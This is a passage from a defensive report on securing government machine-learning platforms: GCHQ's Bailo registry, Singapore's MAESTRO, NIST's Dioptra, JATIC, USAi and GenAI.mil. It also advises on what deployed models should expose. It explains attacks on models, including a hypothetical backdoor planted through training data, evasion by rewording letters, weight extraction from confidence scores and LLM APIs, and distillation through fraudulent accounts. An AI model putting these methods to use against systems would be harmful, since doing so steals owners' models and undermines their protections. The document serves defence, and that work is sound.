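Edits are another weak point, because an owner can add files to an existing release or delete files from it. Suppose the reviewers approve version 14 on Monday and someone replaces its weights on Tuesday. Unless the edit triggers a new review, the release will still be approved, but with weights the reviewers never saw. The upload instructions don't include a step for supplying a hash or signature either. The office could fix this by putting the hash of the weights on the model card, asking reviewers to check it, and configuring its servers to refuse any file that doesn't match. GCHQ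 already does something similar for its own software. The listing for version 3.5.0 of its client, *bailo*, includes hashes and a signed record that links the file to the project's code repository.

### Mirroring between networks

Organisations with sensitive work often keep their networks separate, so a model that one team builds on a research network may have to run on another network where that team has no account. Bailo handles this with mirroring. According to GCHQ's *Creating a mirrored model*, a user on the receiving side creates a mirrored entry with the original model's identifier, and someone on the source side then exports the model to fill in that entry. The developers added support for importing releases and their files, and for choosing which versions to transfer, according to release notes on Safety from spring 2025.

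The mirrored card is read-only, so the receiving team can't delete a limitation that the original developers recorded. According to GCHQ's *Editing a mirrored model card*, the team can add its own information, which survives later updates and appears beneath the source's answer, so readers can tell who wrote what.

The mirrored entry changes only when someone exports the original again. If the research team discovers on Monday that the model misreads handwritten letters and the next export is on Friday, the operational team uses an outdated card until then. Local notes can also become wrong. A note that "this limitation does not affect us" might have been true in March, but it will still be there in June when the source's answer above it describes a more serious limitation. The office should therefore reread its notes after each export.

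A mirrored model is also no more trustworthy than its source, because the copy includes any poisoned weights or mistaken answers. If the receiving network holds more sensitive data, its own reviewers should test the model again.

### Deletion, webhooks and audit logs

According to GCHQ's *Deleting a model*, a user with permission can delete a model by typing its exact name. This removes its releases, files, images, scan results, reviews, access requests and tokens from use. GCHQ's *Deleting a file* explains that deleting a file also removes it from every release that contained it. The releases remain, so the tax office could later find an entry for version 13 but no weights to restore.

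Bailo keeps deleted items for a time. GCHQ's *Soft deletion* says this is to prevent accidental loss, support audits, and allow recovery in extremely rare cases. Users should assume that they can't get a deleted item back, because GCHQ does not guarantee that administrators can restore it. Since the data may still exist, deletion in Bailo may not be enough if a taxpayer has a legal right to have a letter erased and one of the model's files contains a copy.

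Administrators can also delete a schema, but Bailo then deletes every model that uses it. Making the schema inactive is safer because it lowers the schema's priority in the interface without affecting existing models.

A webhook is a message that one program automatically sends to another when something happens. Bailo can send one when a user creates or updates a release, responds to a review or requests access. The message about an updated release is especially useful to the tax office, because it could trigger a check on whether anyone has changed an approved file. GCHQ's sample message about a review includes the model, the version and the reviewer's role, but not the decision, so the receiving program would have to look that up. The list of events does not include deleting a model or changing its card.

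An administrator can connect Bailo to Stroom, which receives a log of events and provides a fuller audit trail. This connection is optional, and without it an organisation would depend on Bailo's own database to investigate misuse of Bailo. An intruder who controlled that database could alter the evidence. A log on another system, with different administrators, is much harder to falsify.

### Which principles Bailo supports

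The 15 principles in the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* cover far more than a registry can do. Bailo strongly supports one, partially supports nine, and does little to support the other five.

| NCSC principle | Support | What Bailo adds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Raise awareness | None | Staff still need training |
| 1.2 Model the threats | None | A form can ask for a threat model, but people have to write it |
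| 1.3 Minimise an adversary's knowledge | Partial | Users must apply before they can download files; the organisation decides what to publish |
| 1.4 Analyse vulnerabilities | Partial | Release review provides an occasion for a security review, but Bailo does not attack the model |
| 2.1 Secure the supply chain | Partial | Scanners look for malicious code, but not for poisoned data |
| 2.2 Secure development infrastructure | Partial | Permissions and tokens protect stored models, but not the training machines |
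| 2.3 Manage the life cycle of models and datasets | Strong | Cards, versions, owners, releases and search |
| 2.4 Choose a suitable model | None | Developers choose the model before they register it |
| 3.1 Protect information that could help an attack | Partial | Access requests limit who gets the weights; they don't limit what a running model reveals |
| 3.2 Monitor and log user activity | Partial | Optional logs cover the registry, but not necessarily queries to a model running elsewhere |
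| 4.1 Manage continual learning | Partial | Each new version can be a release, but frequent retraining would overwhelm reviewers |
| 4.2 Sanitise inputs | None | This happens in the system that runs the model |
| 4.3 Manage incidents and vulnerabilities | Partial | Access requests help staff find affected users |
| 5.1 Decommission assets | Partial | Deletion stops new downloads |
| 5.2 Share lessons | None | People have to write and publish them |

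These ratings describe what Bailo is designed to do. An installation with the default forms and no scanners would score lower. An organisation could raise some of the partial ratings, for example by writing a program that runs a fixed set of attacks after each new release and posts the results.

### A poisoned model with an accurate card

Suppose a contractor has planted a backdoor in the tax office's training letters without the model owner's knowledge. The owner fills in the model card honestly, and every answer is correct. The scanners detect nothing, and the reviewers approve the release.

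A longer form would not necessarily help. An owner's assurance that the training data is free of poisoning would be as weak as a supplier's certificate. It would be more useful to ask for the result of a check that the data could fail, such as the disagreement rate from relabelling a sample of the contractor's letters. An owner who hasn't done the check would then have to do it or leave a gap that the reviewers can see.

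Bailo becomes much more useful once someone discovers the backdoor. Staff can trace other affected models through their cards, then check the access requests to see which teams received permission to use each one, so they know whom to contact.

### A reviewer who lacks the expertise to object

The senior responsible officer may be a manager who understands tax appeals but not model weights, and who has little basis for requesting changes to a technical card while a team waits to start work. A technical reviewer can help with releases, but only if the organisation employs someone qualified for the role. The role appears as "mtr" in GCHQ's sample webhook message, presumably short for model technical reviewer.

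The reviewer affects how many faulty releases are approved. Suppose, for example, that five out of 100 releases have a serious fault. A specialist sends back three of the five, along with ten sound releases that seem suspicious. Of the 87 releases approved, two are faulty, or 2.3 per cent. If a reviewer approves everything, the rate stays at 5 per cent. Bailo displays "approved" in both cases, so a later user cannot tell which kind of review took place.

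Asking reviewers to write down what they checked would make the difference visible. The office could also look at how often each reviewer requests changes. If a reviewer has approved 200 releases in a row, their colleagues' work may be exceptionally good, but the reviewer probably isn't reading the forms.

Periodic card reviews are even less independent. In GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*, the model's owner both sets the due date and carries out the review. Bailo creates a review only if the owner has set a date. Owners usually know the model best, so it is sensible to have them correct outdated details, but their reviews are a poor check on their own carelessness.

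### Copies that remain after approval ends

Bailo can stop further downloads of a model, but it can't disable copies already on another organisation's servers. If the tax office withdraws a model after the pensions office has downloaded it, the pensions office still has the file. The end date on an access request shows when people should stop using the model, but Bailo can't enforce that date on downloaded copies.

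Deleting the model too quickly could make things worse, because Bailo also removes the access requests from view. The tax office would lose its easiest way of finding out who might have a copy, just when it needs to warn them. A safer order is to:

1. save the list of access requests, the release details and the hashes of the affected files;
2. cancel the tokens so that nobody else downloads the model;
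3. tell each user to stop running it, and ask for confirmation;
4. delete the model only after the investigation no longer needs the records.

The access requests show who had permission but not who downloaded the files, and a user may have passed a copy to a colleague. Download logs would narrow the search. The office could also have its own systems check every day that a model's hash is still on an approved list, and refuse to run the model if it isn't. That only works on machines the office controls, so it would have to require everyone else to run the check as a condition of access.

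### Security that GCHQ leaves to the administrator

GCHQ expects administrators to provide their own authentication. Without it, everyone logs in as "user". Reviews and access requests then lose most of their value, because one person could submit a release, approve it and grant access to it, and the records would show only "user".

The development version also came with weak credentials. In late 2025 GCHQ's introductory file listed a database with no password and a file store whose username and password were both "minioadmin". GCHQ called these intentionally basic and recommended changing them. It also labels the simplest version to install, which runs from a single container, unsuitable for production. In the 2026 edition, GCHQ adds a build with more production-ready users and settings, and recommends its own configuration files for large installations.

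This is normal for a development kit, but it falls short of being secure by default. GCHQ has some excuse, because it can't know whether an organisation identifies its staff by smart card, certificate or password, but it could prevent Bailo from starting in production until the administrator has set up a login system. Without that check, an office with few security staff may try the demonstration version, find that it works, and start storing real models in it.

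### What is publicly known about its use

GCHQ's public documentation does not state how many models or users its own installation has, how often reviewers send releases back, or whether Bailo has ever stopped an attack. The best clue to internal use is GCHQ's *Accessibility Statement*, which describes an app run by "the Bailo team as part of GCHQ" and refers to internal complaint procedures because of the nature of the UKIC, the UK's intelligence community. People in the intelligence agencies therefore probably use Bailo, but the statement names no agency other than GCHQ. The team last tested the app in December 2025, for accessibility rather than security.

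Figures from outside GCHQ suggest modest public interest in Bailo. Ecosyste.ms recorded 92 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) and 18 copies of the repository in February 2026. GCHQ's GitHub page lists about 33,300 stars for CyberChef, its tool for decoding and analysing data. DepScope counted 572 downloads of Bailo's Python client in a week in April 2026. Downloads are an unreliable measure of how many people use the software, because one automated system can download a package hundreds of times and an isolated government network might download it once for thousands of people. The nearly 12,000 recorded changes to the code by 2026 are firmer evidence that GCHQ takes the project seriously.

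## Other government platforms for building, testing and running models

Developers need more than a registry such as Bailo. They also need somewhere to train a model, attack it and run it, and governments have built software for those jobs too. The platforms fall into four kinds, according to the main job each one does:

- A registry records models and releases them to approved users.
- A workbench gives a team the data connections, computing power and tools to train a model and put it into service.
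- A test bed runs experiments that measure how well a model performs, including under attack.
- A hosted service gives officials access to models that somebody else has trained, usually through a chat page or an API.

The tax office could train its letter-sorting model on a workbench, attack it in a test bed and keep the approved version in a registry. Its clerks could use an LLM on a hosted service to draft replies, so the office would not need to download a model.

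### Why governments build their own

Many departments keep sensitive data on networks with no open route to the public internet, so someone has to bring the models, software libraries and computing power inside. *Machine Learning & AI Enterprise-level Secure Tool-Suite for Reliable Operations (MAESTRO)*, a page from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), describes this work as complex and resource-intensive, which is GovTech's main argument for doing it once for all agencies.

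Shared platforms can also spare agencies repeated approvals. In the US government, an authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's risks and let it run, and getting one can take months. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer of the General Services Administration (GSA) said that without his agency's platform, agencies end up "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways". GSA offers to do the buying and testing for them, which he called the "boring work".

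USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) audited 82 AI uses in operation at the US Department of Agriculture and found that staff had put 73 of them into service without an authorisation to operate (ATO). Two of the other nine lacked required documents, leaving seven with both an ATO and the required documents. The inspectors couldn't confirm that 82 was the right total, because the department relied on owners to report their own systems once a year. A missing ATO does not prove that a system is insecure, and the audit did not count break-ins.

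A shared platform would have solved only part of the problem. The inspectors said the department had put adoption ahead of security, which it could also do on a shared platform. Each use also needs its own decision. Even if a platform is secure enough to hold taxpayers' letters, the tax office still has to decide whether it should use the platform to set penalties.

### MAESTRO, Singapore's workbench

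GovTech built MAESTRO on Amazon's cloud tools. Public officers can use it only from the government intranet, with a government account and a suitable government-issued computer. It accepts data classified up to Confidential (Cloud-Eligible) and Sensitive High, but Sensitive High data must come directly from an agency's own systems.

If the tax office were a Singaporean agency, it would build its letter-sorting model roughly as follows:

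1. The office's chief information officer signs a letter of undertaking and names an administrator, a project lead and the data scientists or engineers.
2. The project lead uses MAESTRO's web portal to add members and set their access.
3. The team connects its database of letters. It can first use Cloak, a government privacy tool, to find and mask personal details.
4. A data scientist starts from a ready-made template in R or Python and trains the model, or picks an existing model from a catalogue.
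5. MLflow, which MAESTRO runs for its users, tracks each experiment and the versions of the model.
6. The team deploys the model at an endpoint, an address to which the office's post-room software sends a letter and from which it receives a category.
7. A dashboard shows the model's activity and costs.

GovTech sets the security permissions in advance to match the government's IT rules. This is closer to secure by default than Bailo, whose administrators have to supply their own login system. But GovTech's feature list does not include tests for evasion or poisoning, or a compulsory review before deployment, so a team could follow every step above and deploy a model that nobody had tried to attack. The catalogue also includes models from Hugging Face, which, like any downloaded model, may contain hidden faults.

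GovTech reports more than 800 users in 40 agencies and more than 150 project teams, roughly double the 450 users and 70 teams it reported earlier. Deployed models receive an average of 200,000 calls a month. That is modest, since one tax office using a model to sort 10,000 letters every working day would make about as many. Many of the teams are probably still experimenting or run their models only occasionally.

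The agency also says that each user agency saves S$2 million by not building an equivalent system, but this is hard to check. SkillsFuture Singapore, the national training agency, estimated that a similar system would take about six person-months to develop. That labour would normally cost far less than S$2 million, so either most of the claimed saving comes from equipment and upkeep, or the two estimates describe different systems. The total saving also depends on how many of the 40 agencies would have built their own.

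GovTech reports that the housing board saves about 26 working days a year because it no longer retrains its models by hand, and another 52 on maintenance and upgrades. According to GovTech, a model at the manpower ministry also raised the accuracy of occupational labels from 40 to 70 per cent. These figures measure convenience and performance, not security.

An older GovTech page, *MAESTRO*, describes the platform as a proof of concept, but GovTech dates its production features to August 2023. The platform was still free to use in June 2026, though its selection of models had begun to look old. GovTech listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, among the models available from Amazon's Singapore data centres, but users could also reach newer models such as GPT-5 through another cloud.

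### Dioptra, a test bed for attacks

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence developed Dioptra to make experiments that attack ML models repeatable. Results are hard to compare when teams use different models, data and settings. NIST's *Dioptra* describes the platform as a place for ML security researchers to organise and run tests, and NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* links it to "Measure", the part of NIST's AI risk framework about assessing and tracking risks. The source code is public, so organisations outside the US government can use it.

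A Dioptra experiment consists of separate components: a dataset, a model, an attack and perhaps a defence. The user lists them in a short text file and starts the run from a web page or a Python program. After seeing the results, the user can replace one component and run the experiment again. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) explains that easy swapping is central to the design. If only the defence has changed, a large enough difference in the results is probably due to the defence.

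Suppose, for example, that the tax office's sorting model files 98 per cent of ordinary letters correctly, but only 80 per cent of letters to which an attacker has added misleading phrases. The office repeats the test with a filter that removes suspicious phrases. Accuracy on hostile letters rises to 90 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary letters falls to 97 per cent, because the filter sometimes deletes something important. If h of the day's 10,000 letters are hostile, then each day the filter

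- prevents 0.10 × h errors, and
- causes 0.01 × (10,000 − h) errors.

With ten hostile letters a day, it prevents one error and causes about 100, so it is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Dioptra can help the office measure the four accuracies, but the office still has to estimate how many attackers there are and how much harm they could do.

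According to SC Media, Dioptra measures the effects of evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. "Oracle" is an older name for what the NCSC calls privacy attacks. NIST first built Dioptra for image classifiers, so the tax office would probably have to write or find attacks on text.

The test bed also needs protection, because it may hold both a model and a working attack on it. In 2024 NIST said that Dioptra had user logins but that access controls were "coming soon". A team sharing an installation with others then would have needed to keep its most sensitive models elsewhere. NIST was still presenting Dioptra in 2026, with a half-hour session on 9 June in its *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026). These descriptions all come from NIST or repeat what it has said, and they do not show how many organisations have used Dioptra to find and fix a weakness.

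### JATIC, the Pentagon's testing tools

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of tools for testing the US Defense Department's AI models. It belongs to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which asked companies in November 2022 to develop prototypes (Bennet, 2022). Kitware, one of the contractors, writes in *CDAO JATIC* that JATIC was created because military programmes were writing their own test tools, with few guarantees that these were mature or would work together.

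*Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools*, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes JATIC as a suite of interoperable tools. Interoperability reduces the amount of connecting code developers have to write. If 20 models and 10 tools share no common interface, developers may need a separate connector for each of the 200 pairs. With a common interface, they need only one for each model and one for each tool, or 30 in total.

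CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides, lists three problems: testers with too little experience of AI, tools that are hard to use across the department's many environments, and a lack of tools for testing under realistic operating conditions. Unrealistic conditions can make test results misleading. For example, a model might detect 95 per cent of vehicles in clear aerial photographs but only 60 per cent in fog. If 30 per cent of flights take place in fog, its average detection rate would be 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 per cent, so a test using only clear photographs would overstate its performance by 10.5 percentage points.

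CDAO restricted JATIC to testing models and started with image classification and object detection. It reasoned that many missions could share such tools, whereas later stages of testing need specialist knowledge of each mission. Bennet lists language processing, systems integration, tests of how people and machines work together, and performance monitoring as out of scope. JATIC would therefore not have covered the tax office's LLM. A vision model that passes JATIC's tests could also fail in use, for example because its operator misreads the display.

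CDAO still lists JATIC, now under the name Department of War, which the department has also used since September 2025. There is little public evidence of how well JATIC works. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), by the department's inspector general (DoD OIG), found CDAO overdue on governance work, but that finding concerns the office, not JATIC's tools. Some military audits are also classified, including a February 2026 DoD OIG evaluation of how an intelligence agency integrated Maven, another military AI system.

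### USAi and GenAI.mil, two hosted services

GSA, which supplies technology and other services to US federal agencies, launched the USAi platform in August 2025. GSA staff developed the chat page, API and management console, while companies supply the models. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026).

GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* explains that an agency first signs a memorandum with GSA, which sets up a dedicated environment for it. Employees log in, accept the rules of use, and type questions or upload files. They can also compare models from different companies side by side, while managers follow usage on dashboards (GSA, 2025). Developers can connect other software through the API.

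The most detailed account of the platform's security is GSA (2026), a privacy assessment of GSA's own use of it. Every user must log in with multi-factor authentication, and the system encrypts data, restricts access by role and logs activity. GSA deletes or sanitises the raw prompts and responses after 30 days. GSA's contracts forbid the model companies from training on government data. A GSA committee approves uses of the system, and any software that connects through the API needs its own approval and privacy review.

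These controls mostly protect accounts and data. Each prompt still goes to a model company, and GSA relies on training and reminders to keep employees from including personal details that the task doesn't need. GSA does not independently check whether answers are correct, and tells users to review them. A clerk who drafted a tax reply on such a service would have the same duty to check it as one whose office had downloaded the model.

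GSA's evidence for USAi's benefits is mostly favourable comments from unnamed users. One, from a small agency, said the agency could not have had these capabilities otherwise. In GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*, Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at the Defense Department, said the platform was not "super novel" but could encourage people to use AI.

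The Pentagon's own hosted service, GenAI.mil, is much larger. It opened in December 2025 to military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Users can chat with a model, upload documents for it to draw on, and search the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The service began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT underwent months of security testing before it was approved for unclassified work. But JTNC, a military networking centre, says the Pentagon's press release about adopting ChatGPT did not address specific concerns such as data leakage.

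Officials have given different figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about 500,000 of them almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure from another senior official. A single week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the service, so the officials were probably counting different things or using figures from different dates. In May the department had reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user in just over five months. Since some people used it daily, many others must have tried it only a few times.

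### Which stages each platform supports

| Platform | Data | Training | Testing | Review | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailo (registry) | Data cards | No | Optional file scanners | Approval of releases and access | Supplies files to approved users | Activity in the registry |
| MAESTRO (workbench) | Links to agency systems, masking | Yes | Tracks experiments | None listed | Endpoints for other software | Model activity and costs |
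| Dioptra (test bed) | Test datasets | Only for experiments | Attacks and defences | No | No | No |
| JATIC (test bed) | Labelled test images | No | Vision models at first | No | No | Out of scope at first |
| USAi (hosted service) | Prompts and uploaded files | No | Side-by-side comparison | Approval of each use | Chat and API | Logs and dashboards |

A government could combine several platforms to cover the whole life of a model, but somebody would have to connect them. For example, if a tax office tested version 14 of a model in Dioptra and released it through Bailo, it would need to compare hashes to confirm that both platforms held the same file.

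### The case for buying commercial tools

A large AI company can spread its development costs over millions of customers, and its newest models are usually better than anything a ministry could train. Government platforms also go out of date, and staff who have to use an old model may turn to an unapproved public one, leaving the government with less control than if it had bought a good service.

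Pentagon officials make this argument from experience. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. He said they had "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, and that 1.7 million people had since used GenAI.mil.

User numbers for GenAI.mil and the older systems reflect how widely the Pentagon has distributed each one more than which is better. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from the Special Operations Association of America (SOAA), reports that about 700,000 people used just one of the older systems, the laboratory's NIPRGPT. It also cites a defence official who found NIPRGPT more capable than the early GenAI.mil. Parham attributes NIPRGPT's popularity to everyone in the department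 having access by default. GenAI.mil has the same advantage, and the defence secretary has encouraged its widespread use (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The prices agencies pay for these services can also change. McGreevy and Mizell (2026), in *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*, reported that GSA obtained a 50 per cent discount on OpenAI's models for federal agencies in September 2026, with no minimum spend. Earlier that month, Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported that several of GSA's deals with AI companies were about to expire with no clear public plan for what would follow, and that agencies would now have to pay a platform fee for USAi on top of their usage costs. An agency that has built its work around either kind of service has to accept the new price or pay to move.

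Isolated networks used to be a strong reason for governments to build their own platforms, but this is changing for the largest customers. Mazol said the Pentagon would extend commercial frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. A tax office has less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so a company may be less willing to install its latest model on the office's own servers.

Governments both build and buy parts of these platforms. MAESTRO runs on Amazon's tools, and USAi and GenAI.mil offer commercial models. It usually makes sense to buy models and computing power, because a government's needs there are much like anyone else's. Login systems, approvals and links to government data are better candidates for building in-house. So are tests, because a supplier has an interest in a good result and the buyer needs some way to check it. Governments also have to maintain what they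 build. CDAO announced that it would end support for GAMECHANGER, its separate in-house search tool for defence policy, and offer policy search through GenAI.mil.

### Whether sharing a platform makes agencies safer

One expert team can configure a shared platform better than 40 small teams could each configure their own. It can also fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas some of the 40 teams would probably fix it late. But an intruder who takes control of the shared platform may reach every agency. Mistakes can also spread. If a MAESTRO template had a fault that exposed data, every team that started from it might copy the fault.

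GovTech, GSA and the Pentagon give figures for users and savings, but not for breaches before and after agencies moved to a shared platform, so any comparison of security depends on assumptions. Suppose that each of 40 separate platforms has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. Suppose also that a shared platform is better protected and has a 1 per cent chance, but that a breach there affects all 40 agencies.

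| | 40 separate platforms | One shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies affected per year | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one agency is affected | 87% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected | About 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |

The shared platform is five times better on average but far more likely to cause a disaster. It is still the better choice if a breach of 40 agencies is 40 times as bad as a breach of one. But the harm could be much greater than that, because an intruder could combine tax, health and police records, and no unaffected agency would be left to take over urgent work.

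To represent this, suppose the harm grows with the square of K, the number of agencies affected. The average of K² is 5.9 for the separate platforms and 0.01 × 40² = 16 for the shared one, so the separate platforms are now safer. To match them, the shared platform's yearly chance of a breach would have to fall to about 0.37 per cent, roughly one-fourteenth of each separate platform's.

Dividing the shared platform internally can reverse the result again. GSA, for example, gives each partner agency a dedicated environment. If such barriers confined four out of five breaches to a single agency, the average of K² would fall to 0.01 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,600), or about 3.2. But barriers between agencies don't help much if the intruder controls a system that the agencies' environments depend on. GSA's own installation inherits security controls from USAi's core platform, a cloud service, a login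 system and a security monitoring centre. A stolen administrator account in one of these could be much more damaging than a stolen account in one agency.

Two of the assumptions are also doubtful, one favouring separate platforms and the other a shared one. The first is that separate platforms fail independently. Many agencies run the same commercial software on the same few clouds, so a single flaw can hit many platforms at once, and separation offers less protection from a disaster than the table implies. The second is that a shared platform is no more likely to be breached. It is a more valuable target, so attackers will put more effort into it. If that raised its chance of a breach from 1 to 5 per cent, its advantage on average would disappear.

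The case for sharing a platform is therefore strongest for agencies that would otherwise do the work badly or not at all, as the Department of Agriculture often did with its approvals. It is weaker for an agency with a capable security team and unusually sensitive data. An agency that joins should still keep some protection of its own. For example, the tax office could mask personal details before letters reach the platform, keep a copy of its approved sorting model elsewhere, and make sure clerks can still sort the post by hand if the platform goes down.

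## What a deployed model should reveal, log and accept

Once a model is in service, people outside the development team can study it by sending it inputs, comparing the outputs, and reading whatever its owner has published about it. The NCSC advises owners to minimise what an adversary can learn this way, because reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack.

The NCSC places attackers on a scale according to what they know, from open-box attacks, where the attacker has complete information about the model's architecture and weights, to closed-box attacks, where the attacker can only send queries and see the model's decision. Many attackers fall in between. If the tax office mentions in a press release that its sorting model reads only the first page of each letter, an attacker knows where to put misleading phrases without seeing the weights.

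### Why confidence scores help an attacker

Suppose the sorting model returns a probability for each of its 20 categories. Someone who wants a letter to reach a different queue can change one word at a time and keep each change that raises that queue's probability. If the model returns only the category, most changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has to guess until the category changes.

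Exact scores also make the model easier to copy. The sorting model is a linear classifier with 10,001 numbers for each category. The logarithm of the ratio between two categories' probabilities is a sum of differences between their weights, so each set of 20 scores gives 19 equations. An attacker must find 19 × 10,001 = 190,019 differences, and 10,001 suitable letters would provide enough equations. If the model returned only the name of one of the 20 categories, each answer would carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Recovering each difference to 16 bits would then take at least 190,019 × 16 / 4.3 letters, which is about 700,000, or 70 times as many. This calculation is illustrative, and an attacker who wants only a rough copy needs far fewer letters in both cases.

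The NCSC wants a model to return only the required answer unless a user or another process needs more. It acknowledges that some attacks work with only that answer, though they are more technically difficult.

### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that detailed outputs could also expose the weights of commercial LLMs. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI's API let customers see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. By combining these features, they could work out the model's scores for its entire vocabulary.

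An LLM's final layer converts an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so every full list of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns. After about h queries, new lists contain no new patterns, which reveals h. The patterns also reveal the layer's weights, except for a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. Carlini and colleagues found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering the final layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

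OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the team suggested stopping customers from using both features in the same query, because the combination made the attack ten times cheaper. Completely removing the ability to adjust probabilities would have hurt customers who used it to control a model's wording.

The attack recovered only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. But a few dollars' worth of queries revealed the models' sizes, which the owners had kept secret.

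### Copying abilities through distillation

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities more than its exact weights. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, can copy some of those abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, and the technique is also common in legitimate research, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

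The disputed cases involve distillation without the owner's permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar White House accusation in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation.

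The amount of detail in the output matters here too. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produced training data on how to reach answers as well as the answers themselves. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' harvest of data by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. That supports the NCSC's advice to limit detail, although distillers may adapt.

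These defences also affect honest customers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), fewer than 0.1 per cent of the classifiers' decisions are false positives, but a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that the system blocks. If that rate applied to every kind of request, an office that sent 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked.

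Google Cloud expects extraction attacks to spread beyond the leading AI companies as other organisations open their models to customers and the public. A competitor is less of a threat to the tax office than someone who wants taxpayers' data or a way to fool the sorting model.

### The NSA's advice to operators

The most detailed advice for an organisation in the tax office's position is the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries. It is for organisations that run externally built models on their own premises or in a private cloud. The NSA (2024) announcement specifically mentions defence companies and owners of national security systems. An office that downloads an LLM can follow most of the advice, but one that only uses a hosted chat service is outside its scope.

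The NSA and its partners want the person responsible for an organisation's cyber security to be responsible for its AI systems too. They advise operators to require a threat model from the system's main developer, hire outside experts to attack the system before it goes live, and run a full evaluation whenever they change the model. The tax office could require a threat model in a contract for new software, but it has little power to demand one from a company whose model it downloaded for free.

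The NSA has since extended this advice with its documents on data security, distillation, and incidents during training and evaluation. It has also issued joint guidance on supply chains, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

### Matching output to the user's role

People who operate a model need some of the information that would help an attacker. A clerk can spot a fault more quickly if the system shows how confident it was. The NCSC recommends giving each class of user a different level of detail, such as ordinary users, service engineers and administrators. People who need to check the system but aren't fully trusted can see a summary, a chart or rounded values. The tax office might divide access like this:

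| Role | What they see | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | A receipt and the name of the team handling the letter | They need to know whom to contact |
| Post-room clerk | The category and a "please check" flag | They need to catch doubtful cases |
| Service engineer | Rounded scores and daily charts | They need to notice faults |
| Model developer | Exact scores on test letters | They need to measure and repair the model |

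Role-based access control grants access by job, so a rule might open a tax office's drafting tool to all clerks. Where feasible, the NSA prefers attribute-based control, which also takes account of facts about the user, the data or the situation. For example, the tool could open only for a clerk who is assigned to the case and is using an office computer. This would prevent a clerk from looking up a neighbour's tax affairs. But the attributes have to be accurate, so a clerk covering for a sick colleague may be locked out until somebody updates the case.

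### Rate limits and control of accounts

Many attacks need a large number of queries, so the NCSC suggests throttling, or limiting how fast a user can send them. For example, if an attack needs one million queries and each account can send 100 an hour, the attack would take a single account 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

| Accounts | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months |
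| 100 | 100 hours, or just over four days |
| 10,000 | 1 hour |

A rate limit is therefore only as effective as the controls on accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which would take less than seven hours at 100 an hour. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

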